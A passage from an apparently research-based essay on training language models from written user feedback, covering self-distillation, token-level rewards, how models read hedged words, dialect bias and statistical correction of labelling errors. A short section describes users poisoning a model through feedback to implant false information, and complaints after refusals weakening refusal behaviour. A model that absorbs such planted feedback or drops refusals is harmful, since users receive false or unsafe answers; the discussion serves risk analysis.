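|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |

Most of the gains are small but fairly consistent, and they did not come from imitating the answers in the logs. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

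The gains depended partly on the choice of conversations. WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of WildChat, selected for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for corrections. Selecting them meant deciding which conversations contained judgements, one of the decisions that training on raw text might seem to avoid. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval were about half as large, and the score on hard prompts fell slightly. The paper also doesn't compare the method with a reward model trained on the same chats, so it can't show that the text was more useful than ordinal ratings taken from it.

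The same method can adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style. But the simulated user was told to comment only on these preferences, in plain language, which makes its replies much easier to interpret than most real ones.

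*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) provides the best evidence that detail matters. Kara and Ersoy gave the better-informed copy of a model either the correct solution to a problem or a critique that followed the model's own reasoning step by step. Training with the critique scored 5.27 points higher than training with the solution. It also beat GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards by 16.11 points, although that comparison changes the training method as well as the feedback. The critique changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed and left the correct steps alone. However, a separate model wrote the critiques, and few chatbot users would comment on every step.

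### Rewards for passages as a middle course

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges training methods by how much they compress feedback, from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce it to one number. *Text2Grad*, which gives +1 to praised passages and −1 to faulted ones, falls between the two. This records where a fault is but discards the explanation and the severity. Under this method, the dose in the nurse's comment would get −1 whether it was off by 10 percent or by a factor of ten.

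Just showing where an error is can help training a lot. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a program is supposed to check whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order, but it never tries both orders. Standard training gave the whole program a score of −2, and the fault was still there several updates later. *Text2Grad* applied the penalty to the faulty lines, and a single update fixed them. On four coding tests, the model trained this way solved an average of 66.1% of problems, compared with 62.5% for standard training and 61.1% for the starting model.

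The written explanation improved results even though the policy never received it. When GPT-4o marked good and bad passages without reasoning about the code first, the average fell to 59.2%, below the starting model's. Labelling too much of the text also hurt. On the summarisation task, labelling about 70% of the tokens gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.196, compared with 0.291 for selected passages, because most of the labels fell on words that had little to do with quality.

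Other systems use the text and a score together. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) extracts two signals from each user reply, one that evaluates what the model did and one that indicates what it should do differently. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) keeps the usual reward but also trains the policy to predict the critic's comment on each answer. If scores and comments fail in different ways, using both may be more robust than using either alone, but these systems still need a parser to produce the score.

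### Where the interpretation goes

Training on text removes the separate parser, so the model has to interpret the comment. To learn from the nurse's comment, it must work out what "not bad" refers to and how much the dose matters. It does this while calculating token probabilities, without producing an explicit value that a person can inspect.

Training on the text can still be equivalent to maximising a numerical reward. Luo and colleagues prove that the ideal feedback-conditional policy maximises the reward $\log p(c \mid x, y)$, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the dose example, the reward for the comment "The dose is right" is ln 0.6 = −0.51 for a right dose and ln 0.05 = −3.00 for a wrong one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* has a similar result for self-distillation. If users and models behave in certain idealised ways, the average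 training signal for an answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a correction term.

These results are compatible with the argument about lost information. Each comment defines its own reward, so two different complaints can change the policy in different ways, which a shared score could not do. But the results weaken the claim that scalars cause the problem. If the model misunderstands a comment, the hidden reward will also be wrong, and the error will be harder to find.

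It is also harder to measure how often this happens. Researchers can check a parser against human labels, but the evidence that self-distillation interprets replies correctly consists mainly of heatmaps for 24 illustrative exchanges. When a user asked for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative signals. When the user changed the subject by asking "What is 27\*4?", the signals were close to zero. These results are sensible, but a few clear examples don't provide an error rate for messier conversations.

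### Mistaken, sarcastic and malicious comments

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent the correct dose of a medicine and the parent replies, "That's too low, you should double it." The effect of self-distillation depends on how the model responds with that reply in its prompt. If it still favours the correct dose, the probabilities hardly change and it learns little. If it defers to the parent, training makes the correct dose less likely for all users. Protection against mistaken feedback therefore depends on the model's own judgement, which is weakest on the subjects where it most needs correction.

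A feedback-conditional policy is vulnerable in a different way. Luo and colleagues assume that feedback is "non-deceptive", meaning that comments reflect the quality of the answers. Parents who can't check a dose may be sincere and still write "The dose is right" on 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The weights in the earlier example then become 0.12 and 0.48, and the policy gives the right dose 20% of the time, as it did before training.

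Sarcasm might cause less trouble for these methods than for a word list. A model that understands "Great, another wall of text" should treat it as a request for a shorter answer, and a feedback-conditional policy would at least associate the whole sentence with long answers. A weaker model might read "Great" as praise. Neither paper tested sarcastic comments.

Malicious comments are a greater danger. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could implant false information in a model that learns from user feedback, using only prompts and votes. A written reply gives an attacker more control than a vote, because the self-distillation prompt tells the model to use the reply as a guide. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* acknowledges that the method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. It suggests adding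 principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt, but does not test this.

The complaints about correct refusals that damaged WildReward could also cause trouble here. If a user writes "You didn't answer my question" after a refusal, the model may refuse again in hindsight or comply, and only complying would weaken its refusals. The paper's benchmarks covered quality, instructions, coding and knowledge, but none measured whether the trained models still refused harmful requests.

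In *Text2Grad*, Wang and colleagues examined only one kind of faulty feedback, errors in GPT-4o's annotations. Fewer than 3% of the annotations were wrong, mostly because the marked passages were too broad or only loosely related to the critique. To prevent such errors, they required reasoning before any marking and removed or redid annotations whose passages did not appear word for word in the answer. Neither safeguard addresses a rater's mistakes. If a nurse misreads a table and calls a correct dose wrong, the system can quote the dose accurately, assign it −1 and pass both checks.

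### What developers could log

Self-distillation already produces a signal for each token, which developers could save in place of a score. Displayed as colours over the answer, the signal shows which words a comment would make more or less likely. If "The dose is wrong" mainly affected the greeting, a reviewer would notice at once. But the colours show only the comment's effect on the words already in the answer, so a strong negative signal on the dose doesn't reveal whether the model now favours a higher or lower one.

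Developers could find out how the model interpreted a reply by having it write a complete new answer with the reply in its prompt, then saving the original and new answers side by side. A nurse could check the revised dose without understanding token probabilities. This takes extra computation, so developers might do it only for a sample of replies and for those with the largest signals. The new answer is also only one of many the model could have written, so it is only partial evidence of how the model interpreted the reply.

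A feedback-conditional policy is harder to audit comment by comment, because each comment is just another training example. Developers can still ask the finished policy the same question with opposite comments, such as "The dose is right" and "The dose is wrong", and check that only the dose changes. Luo and colleagues ran a crude form of this test when they compared favourable and damning comments. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* trains a policy to predict comments, so developers could save each predicted comment next to the real one and look for subjects on which the two regularly differ.

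Developers could also find systematic errors in logs of token signals, if the logs record who wrote each reply. Suppose blunt complaints change the log probabilities of the criticised words by an average of 2, and hedged complaints by 0.2. The model would then learn mostly from blunt users, just as it would with a parser that missed the hedgers' complaints. A small signal may be correct when a user really is unsure, so developers would still need people to read some hedged replies and judge what the users meant.

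## Whether the same words mean the same thing from every rater

A reader who judges what a user meant by a hedged reply has to assume that the user hedges much as other people do. All four approaches rely on a similar assumption, because each applies the same grammar, scale or model to every rater's comments. If two raters use a word differently, a parser that always gives the word the same meaning will misread at least one of them, even if that meaning is right for the average person.

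### The number behind "likely"

Words for doubt are a convenient test because people can convert them into numbers. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Participants estimated how likely Sonia thought rain was, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Each person judged each of 14 expressions twice. They could not check the statements, such as one about whether somebody's boss has two pets, so their own knowledge was unlikely to affect their answers.

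The participants' most common number rose as the expressions became more confident, but individuals often gave different numbers for the same expression. One person's answer matched a randomly chosen person's only about 18% of the time, and someone who always gave the most common number would still have matched only 28% of the time. This measure is strict, since it counts 70 and 75 as a mismatch. By a looser measure, a person's average number for an expression differed from the group's average by about 9 points.

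People use and understand "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that older research found people split into two groups over this word. One group puts it close to zero and the other close to 50%, so an average falls between them.

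A word's meaning also depends on the situation. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. People hedge more when they address someone of higher status or discuss serious consequences. A nurse who writes "The dose is possibly too high" may be unsure, or may be certain but polite. A system could in principle use pragmatic inference to tell which, but it would need information about how this nurse usually writes.

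### How language models read words of doubt

Belem and colleagues put the same questions to ten language models. Seven matched people's answers more often than individual people matched one another's. Gemini's answers had a 25% chance of matching a random person's and GPT-4's had a 24% chance, compared with 18% for an individual's. The models did well because they stayed close to the most popular answers. A parser built on one of them would suit typical raters but interpret everyone else's words the same way.

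The models were less reliable when they had their own information about the statement. In a second test, the statements were easy trivia, half of them true and half false. A statement's truth should not affect how confident "Maria believes it is likely" sounds. But the six best models rated the same expressions 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. On 400 more statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed gaps of 6 to 17 points.

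This could distort feedback where it matters most. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a fever medicine, and a nurse writes, "It's possible that the dose is wrong." If the parser is a similar language model with the same mistaken information about the medicine, it will treat "the dose is wrong" as false and underestimate how worried she is. However, Belem and colleagues tested trivia, not feedback, and used models from 2024 or earlier.

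Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions of likelihood and compared the results with a benchmark combining 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave them higher numbers, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its numbers more consistent, but they remained higher than people's.

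Explanations sometimes caused new errors in small models. GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale in at least one trial and gave "impossible" a 90% chance, even though the prompt stated that 0 meant an event would definitely not happen and 100 that it definitely would. In another test, the researchers gave each model a number, had it choose a matching expression, and then separately asked it to convert the expression back. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Developers who choose a small model to save money on millions of comments should run a test like this first.

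In both studies, capable models read most words of doubt roughly as people do. Petridis and colleagues presented the words without a statement that could be true or false, so their results don't show whether newer models still confuse a speaker's confidence with what the models themselves know.

Another 2026 study seems to contradict both, but it measured how models use these phrases, not how they interpret them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, calculated that "very likely" corresponds to a probability of 0.355 when GPT-4o writes it and 0.853 when people do. They had GPT-4o answer science questions with expressions of uncertainty, then found the probability for each expression that best predicted whether the answer was correct. A model can interpret other people's "very likely" correctly and still attach the phrase to answers that are often wrong. Some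 of the numbers also look unstable. "Likely" came out at exactly 0, which would mean that answers using the word were always wrong.

The difference between interpreting a phrase and using it matters when a model writes the feedback, as GPT-4o does in *Text2Grad*. If GPT-4o and a nurse both write that a dose is "very likely correct", a parser that gives the two comments the same value may give GPT-4o's too much weight.

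### "Probably fine" on a five-point scale

In an invented example, two nurses each check the dose in a different answer, and both write "probably fine". The first uses "probably" when she is about 90% sure, and the second when she is about 55% sure. The developer wants a right dose to earn 5 and a wrong one to earn 1, so if $p$ is the chance that the dose is right, the expected rating is

$$\text{rating} = 1 + 4p$$

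The parser uses a typical reading of "probably", here 70%, for both nurses.

| | Chance that the dose is right | Expected rating | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first nurse meant | 90% | 4.6 | 5 |
| What the second nurse meant | 55% | 3.2 | 3 |
| The parser's reading of both | 70% | 3.8 | 4 |

The reward model learns that the answers are equally good, although the nurses themselves would have rated them two points apart. The parser can even put answers in the wrong order. If the second nurse calls another answer "very likely fine" and means 75%, a parser that reads this as 85% will rank that answer above the one the first nurse was 90% sure about.

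The parser's own information would also affect ratings on this scale. A shift of 7 percentage points changes the expected rating by 0.28, which is often lost in rounding. A shift of 49.5 points, the gap Belem and colleagues found for "possible", changes it by almost 2.

Having one nurse compare both answers avoids much of the problem, because she only has to use "probably" consistently. But users who comment in conversation usually see one answer at a time. A single rating also combines quality with confidence. An answer the rater is sure is mediocre would get a 3, and so would one she thinks is equally likely to be perfect or dangerous. Recording quality and confidence separately would distinguish the two, though the parser would still have to estimate how sure "probably" is and how good "fine" is.

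### Anger that the writer did not express

Individual raters use words like "probably" differently, but dialect can cause errors that affect a whole group of raters in the same direction. Most of the evidence concerns African American English, a variety that many African Americans use, with its own grammar, vocabulary and spellings.

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested three sentiment tools, including VADER, and three that score toxicity, meaning how rude or disrespectful a text is. Google's toxicity tool, Perspective, gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 out of 1 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.24. Detoxify, an open-source tool, gave them 0.03 and 0.76. They also scored 500 tweets and compared those containing expressions from a dictionary of African American English with those that didn't.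 A fifth of the tweets without such expressions scored at least 0.25 on Perspective, while a fifth of the tweets with them scored at least about 0.55.

VADER and the other word-list tool were less biased, probably because their lists don't cover the dialect. VADER gave a score of zero to both versions of the sentence above. A tool that skips unfamiliar words won't mistake them for insults, but it also misses any praise or criticism they contain.

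These results are suggestive, but the dictionary is a crude way to identify a dialect. In the interviews that Resende and colleagues also analysed, white speakers from Ohio used slightly more of the listed expressions per sentence than African American speakers did. The researchers also had no record of what the tweets' writers felt, so some of the difference in scores could reflect real differences in feeling.

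Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. They collected human labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles and identified African American English by a range of features, such as leaving out "is" in "She a nurse". When a tweet had many of these features, only African American annotators who spoke the dialect decided which emotions it expressed. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. The error rate for models based on GPT was also more than twice as high in African American English.

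Part of the reason was profanity. In "some random-ass bar", it only adds emphasis, and people who speak the dialect recognise this. Labels from the classifiers and from annotators who didn't speak the dialect depended more on such features than those speakers' labels did. If a parser is tested against human labels and none of the labellers speak the dialect, the people and the parser may make the same mistakes, and their agreement on those mistakes will raise Cohen's kappa.

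The tweets are from 2010 to 2014, only three annotators spoke the dialect, and none of the messages was feedback on an AI system. Still, a satisfaction classifier performs much the same task when it labels a user's message as annoyed or friendly. Dorn and colleagues note that "You're a fool" can sound like an insult to white readers but is often banter among African Americans. If a user writes it after a chatbot's joke, the classifier may record a complaint even though the user enjoyed the joke.

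### Dialect in reward models

Two studies have looked for similar biases in reward models. They are only indirect evidence about misread feedback, because they tested how the models score outputs, not how a parser interprets a rater's comments. They are relevant because reward models and modern parsers are both built on language models, which may have learned the same associations.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a program to translate 1,843 questions from RewardBench, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into African American English. They then checked whether 17 reward models still preferred the better answer. Accuracy fell for every model, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model preferred a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer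 that gave out a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The translation may explain some of the drop. Speakers of the dialect had rated one part of the method only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have reacted partly to odd sentences. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, each pair with the same meaning in both varieties. Six reward models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream versions and nine to the African American ones. But these texts were mostly social media posts with no question attached, which reward models don't normally score.

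The direction of the bias also varied in *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026). Elle gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer after each version. On algorithm problems, the average score was 0.43 higher when the problem was in standard English. When the problem was in African American English, the average was 0.08 higher on logic problems and 0.14 higher on planning problems. Scores on mathematics problems did not differ significantly. All the effects were small, no more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

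Training could also reverse the bias. The base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored problems 0.41 higher when they were written in standard English, but after further training to follow instructions, it scored them 0.19 higher in African American English. If parsers behave the same way, developers can't correct for dialect by adding a fixed amount to some users' scores. The correction would help on some topics and do harm on others, and it might become wrong after the next update.

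### Writers using a second language

A more direct test of misreading compares what a person meant with what a parser concluded. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, did this with product reviews. They gave 124 people the outputs a model should produce on various tasks and asked them to write text that would lead to those outputs. In one task, the output was a rating and the text was a review of food sold on Amazon. Five language models then predicted the intended rating from the review.

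All five models identified the right rating more often for reviews by non-native English speakers than for those by native speakers. GPT-4o was right for 84% of the non-native speakers' reviews and 77% of the native speakers'. For the other four models, the gap was between 2 and 5 points. The kinds of errors also differed. The table shows GPT-4o's results per 100 reviews, calculated from the researchers' rounded percentages. "Western native" refers to people who learned English from native speakers in countries such as Britain and the United States.

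| Writers | Right | Too positive | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native | 84 | 8 | 8 |
| Native | 77 | 14 | 9 |
| Western native | 77 | 16 | 7 |

About 70% of GPT-4o's errors were too positive when the writers were Western native speakers, compared with about half when they were non-native speakers. Reusens and colleagues see this as a sign of cultural differences. One possible explanation is that the Western native speakers understated their criticism and GPT-4o interpreted it literally, while people writing in a second language used plainer terms. If the same happened with comments on chatbots, the policy would learn to overvalue answers that mildly disappointed Western native speakers.

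The task closely resembles what a feedback parser does, and the researchers knew the right answer. But the writers wrote their reviews on request, so they may have been clearer than a frustrated user would be. The models are also from 2024 or earlier.

Average sentiment scores are much weaker evidence, because they don't record what the writer meant. *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (2025) compares the feedback that 474 students received from their peers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment was 0.461 in feedback to native English speakers and 0.441 in feedback to non-native speakers. The scores alone can't show whether the reviewers were kinder to native speakers, thought their work was better, or wrote comments that the sentiment tool misread.

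All of these results are about English. Belem and colleagues warn that "probable" and "very likely" may differ significantly in meaning between English and Chinese, so a parser that accurately interprets expressions of doubt in English would need separate testing in every other language people use with it.

### Adjusting for the rater

The simplest remedy is to have raters use words the same way. Ulmer and colleagues note that some professions, such as intelligence analysis, have standard definitions for words that express doubt. Developers could tell hired raters to write "probably" only when they are 60% to 80% sure, and show them sample answers that deserve a 2, a 3 and a 4. Ordinary users wouldn't see these instructions, just as they wouldn't see the phrasing advice in the grid experiment. Asking for percentages helps only partly, because people tend to prefer giving words rather than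 numbers, and a round number such as 50 is often an approximation.

Another option is to leave the raters as they are and adjust the parser to each one. This requires raters to have stable habits, and there is some evidence that they do. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had labelled how pairs of sentences were related and explained each label. One wrote the longest explanations, for example, and another used the most words like "might". Given a single explanation and its label, a classifier identified the writer about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 explanations from the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

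Recognising a rater's style is easier than knowing what the rater means by "probably". For that, the developer needs some comments that the rater has also scored directly. Suppose a rater's own scores differ from the parser's by a personal offset plus random variation from comment to comment. If the average gap over $n$ comments is $\bar{g}$, the best estimate of the offset is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,\bar{g}$$

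where $\tau$ is the typical size of the offsets among raters and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the random variation, both assumed to follow normal distributions around zero. If $\tau$ is half a rating point and $\sigma$ is one point, the parser should adjust by only 20% of the gap after one comment. It should adjust by 50% after four comments and 90% after 36.

A hired rater can easily score 36 comments, but an ordinary user probably never will. The software developers at Google clicked a rating on only 0.6% of turns. At that rate, collecting 36 ratings would take 6,000 turns, even if every rating came with a comment.

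Calibration can also remove differences that developers should keep. A rater whose scores are always low may write more harshly than others, have higher standards, or have seen worse answers. Developers can rule out the last possibility by having everyone rate the same answers. To tell harsh language from high standards, they need to ask about a fact, such as how sure each rater is that a particular dose is right.

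Adjusting for a person's group instead of the individual invites stereotyping. A developer with too few comments from one person might tell the parser that this user is a non-native speaker or comes from a culture where people understate complaints, but the parser would then exaggerate the mild remarks of anyone in the group who already writes bluntly. Labels can also affect a model in ways that developers don't intend. On tasks with a correct answer, three of the five models that Reusens and colleagues tested did significantly better for native speakers. When the prompt correctly stated whether the writer was a native speaker, all five did. Those tasks didn't involve interpreting opinions, but they show that a label can widen the gap between native and non-native speakers.

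Using a rater's own past comments avoids group labels but is also difficult. Chen and colleagues gave small language models up to 50 of a person's earlier labels and explanations and asked them to respond as that person would. The results were limited and unstable. Training a separate version of the model for each person worked better, which might be practical for four hired raters but much less so for millions of users.

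Asking the rater requires no history and no assumptions about groups. After "probably fine", the system could ask, "How sure are you that the dose is right?" As with an unclear target, it should ask only when a mistake would be serious and the possible readings would lead to different ratings, as they do here. Using the answer to interpret later comments is risky, because a nurse may use "possible" differently for a spelling mistake and an overdose. If the rater doesn't reply, the parser can record "probably fine" as a range from 3 to 5 instead of a 4, and the training program can give it less weight than a clear verdict.

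## Whether interpretation errors cancel out

Developers can't ask a follow-up question about every unclear comment, so some misreadings will stay in the data. People often hope these errors cancel out. If a parser reads some comments as harsher than intended and others as kinder, the average over a million comments might still be right.

### The parser as a measuring instrument

Social scientists face the same problem when they have language models label speeches or news articles and then draw conclusions from the labels. Many now treat the model as a measuring instrument that needs calibration. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to decide in advance how closely the model must agree with expert labels, based on how they will use the results. A parser may be accurate enough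 to count complaints but not to show which users complain more.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that even a model with 95% accuracy can badly distort an estimate if its errors are related to whatever the researchers are studying. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that to avoid this, the errors must average zero for every combination of the variables in the analysis. For feedback, that means every group of raters, every topic and every kind of answer.

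Even random errors shrink the measured differences between answers. Suppose 20% of the comments on one answer are complaints, and 30% of those on another. A parser that catches 80% of complaints and wrongly flags 5% of other comments will flag 20% and 27.5%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. The same happens with comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, if one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's, people prefer it 88% of the time. If a parser reverses a random 10% of their choices, the recorded preference drops to 80% and the learned reward gap to 1.4. But the better answer still ranks higher, and more data makes the ranking more certain.

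Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose 20% of the comments from each of two groups are complaints. The parser catches 90% of the complaints from the group that writes bluntly and 70% from the group that hedges, with a 5% false alarm rate for both.

| | Blunt group | Hedging group |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints caught | 20% × 90% = 18% | 20% × 70% = 14% |
| False alarms | 80% × 5% = 4% | 80% × 5% = 4% |
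| Total flagged | 22% | 18% |

If the groups are the same size, the parser flags 20% of all comments, which is the correct overall rate, and 92% of its labels are correct. But its flag rates for the two groups differ by 4 points, even though the groups are equally dissatisfied. With 100 comments from each group, chance could easily explain the gap. With 10,000 from each, the gap is seven times its standard error, so more data makes the false conclusion look more certain.

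Training can turn this small gap into a large change in behaviour. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are long and half are short. Long answers annoy 40% of blunt users, short ones annoy 40% of hedging users, and nobody has any other complaint. Each kind of answer therefore displeases 20% of users, but the parser flags 22% of the comments on long answers and 18% of those on short ones. A policy trained on these labels will drift towards short answers. If it ends up giving only short answers, the flagged share falls from 20% to 18%, which looks like progress even though 20% of users are still dissatisfied. All of those users are now in the hedging group.

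### When a model's labels change the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models perform 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They used at least five prompts per task and collected 13 million labels.

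The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the same structure as the two-group example. Each hypothesis was that a label was more common in one set of texts than in another, for instance that right-wing positions were more common in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels gave a different result from the human labels. The overall risk in the table is the average of two error rates, one for cases where the human labels showed a significant difference and one for cases where they didn't.

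| Source of labels | Invented a difference | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Random labels missed nearly every real difference between groups but rarely produced a false one, because they were unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in about a quarter of the cases where human labels showed none. Some of these cases were borderline. When the human result fell just short of statistical significance, the risk of a false positive approached 70%, and a different sample of texts might have changed the human result too. But the researchers also randomly corrupted correct labels until their F1 matched a model's. On some tasks, several models' labels led to more wrong conclusions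 than the corrupted labels did, which suggests that the models' errors tended to go in one direction.

In one task, even a model and prompt with an F1 of 93% had a 50% risk of leading to a wrong conclusion. Cohen's kappa can mislead in the same way. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o judged whether 2,300 headlines supported the view that global warming is a serious concern. Its kappa with human labels was 0.57, higher than in the paper's tests on politeness and political bias. Yet headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were less likely to support that view according to the human labels, while GPT-4o's labels indicated the opposite.

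The result often depended on the choice of model and prompt. Each hypothesis was tested with at least 90 combinations of the two. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a difference, and for 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. These figures are less alarming than they may seem, because a single bad combination was enough for a hypothesis to count. But developers who try several prompts and keep the one whose results they like best risk choosing one that gives a wrong result.

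The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but their errors may still be related to the groups.

Voting among several models helps only if they misread different comments. *JABER* (2026) warns that language models used as judges often make similar errors, especially if they share training data or prompts, so their votes provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If five models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces random variation only as much as 1.7 independent models would.

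### Correcting an average with human labels

Researchers can correct an average without improving the parser. The method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses a small set of human labels to estimate how far a model's errors have shifted a result. For an average, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives a simple formula:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - f_j)$$

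The first term is the average of the parser's labels $f$ over all $N$ comments. The second is the average difference between the human label $h$ and the parser's label over $n$ comments chosen at random for human checking.

In the hedging group, the parser labels 18% of comments as containing a complaint. People who check a random subset will find that it missed a complaint in about 6% of comments and raised a false alarm in about 4%. Adding the 2-point difference brings the estimate to 20%. With 400 checked comments, the standard error of this correction is $\sqrt{0.10 - 0.02^2}/\sqrt{400}$, or about 1.6 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2 points, so the parser's labels add as much precision as about 240 more human labels.

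The correction for the blunt group is about −2 points, which reduces the false gap between the groups to about zero. But with 400 checked comments in each group, the corrected gap has a standard error of 2 points, which makes real differences hard to find. If one group really were 4 points more dissatisfied, a standard significance test would miss the difference about half the time. Reducing the standard error for one group to half a point would take about 4,000 checked comments.

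The subset has to be random, or at least chosen with known probabilities. If reviewers check only the comments the parser flagged, they will find the false alarms but none of the missed complaints. Their correction will then lower the hedging group's figure from 18% to 14%, further from the truth.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the idea to analyses with several variables, such as how complaints depend on a user's age, language and topic together. Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives each comment a corrected value:

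$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(h_i - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is a prediction of the human label, based on the parser's label and other information about the comment. $R_i$ is 1 if a person has checked the comment and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing it for checking. The model that predicts a comment's label is never trained on that comment, so it can't memorise the human label. The researchers then analyse the corrected values as if they were the true labels.

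If people check a random 400 of 20,000 comments, $\pi_i$ is 0.02. In the simplest version, where the prediction is just the parser's label, a missed complaint among the checked comments gets a value of 50 and a false alarm gets −49. All other comments keep the parser's 0 or 1. With 24 missed complaints and 16 false alarms, the corrections add 400 to the total and 0.02 to the average, the same 2 points as before.

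In one of Egami and colleagues' tests, a language model judged whether texts contained misinformation and was right 78% of the time. Its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials. After correction with 100 human labels, the estimate had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true share in 96% of trials. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity task where the model was right only 57% of the time, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so the model's labels barely improved the estimate.

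In confidence-driven inference, which Gligorić and colleagues propose, the language model estimates how likely each of its labels is to be right, and people check more of the doubtful ones. The correction weights each checked comment by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a comment with a 10% chance counts 10 times and one with a 1% chance counts 100 times. This keeps the doubtful comments from dominating the average. The method also multiplies the model's labels by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the error. If the labels are useless, this number can fall to 0, leaving only the human labels. Across five estimates, 500 human labels used this way gave as much precision as 650 to 2,100 human labels alone.

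Baumann and colleagues tested both methods on their hypotheses. When they mixed human and model labels without any correction, they got false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to about the intended 5% with just 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it considerably. However, both methods missed more real differences than the uncorrected mix did, by up to 60 percentage points. This is because, as in the two-group example, a corrected gap has a larger standard error and must be wider to be detected.

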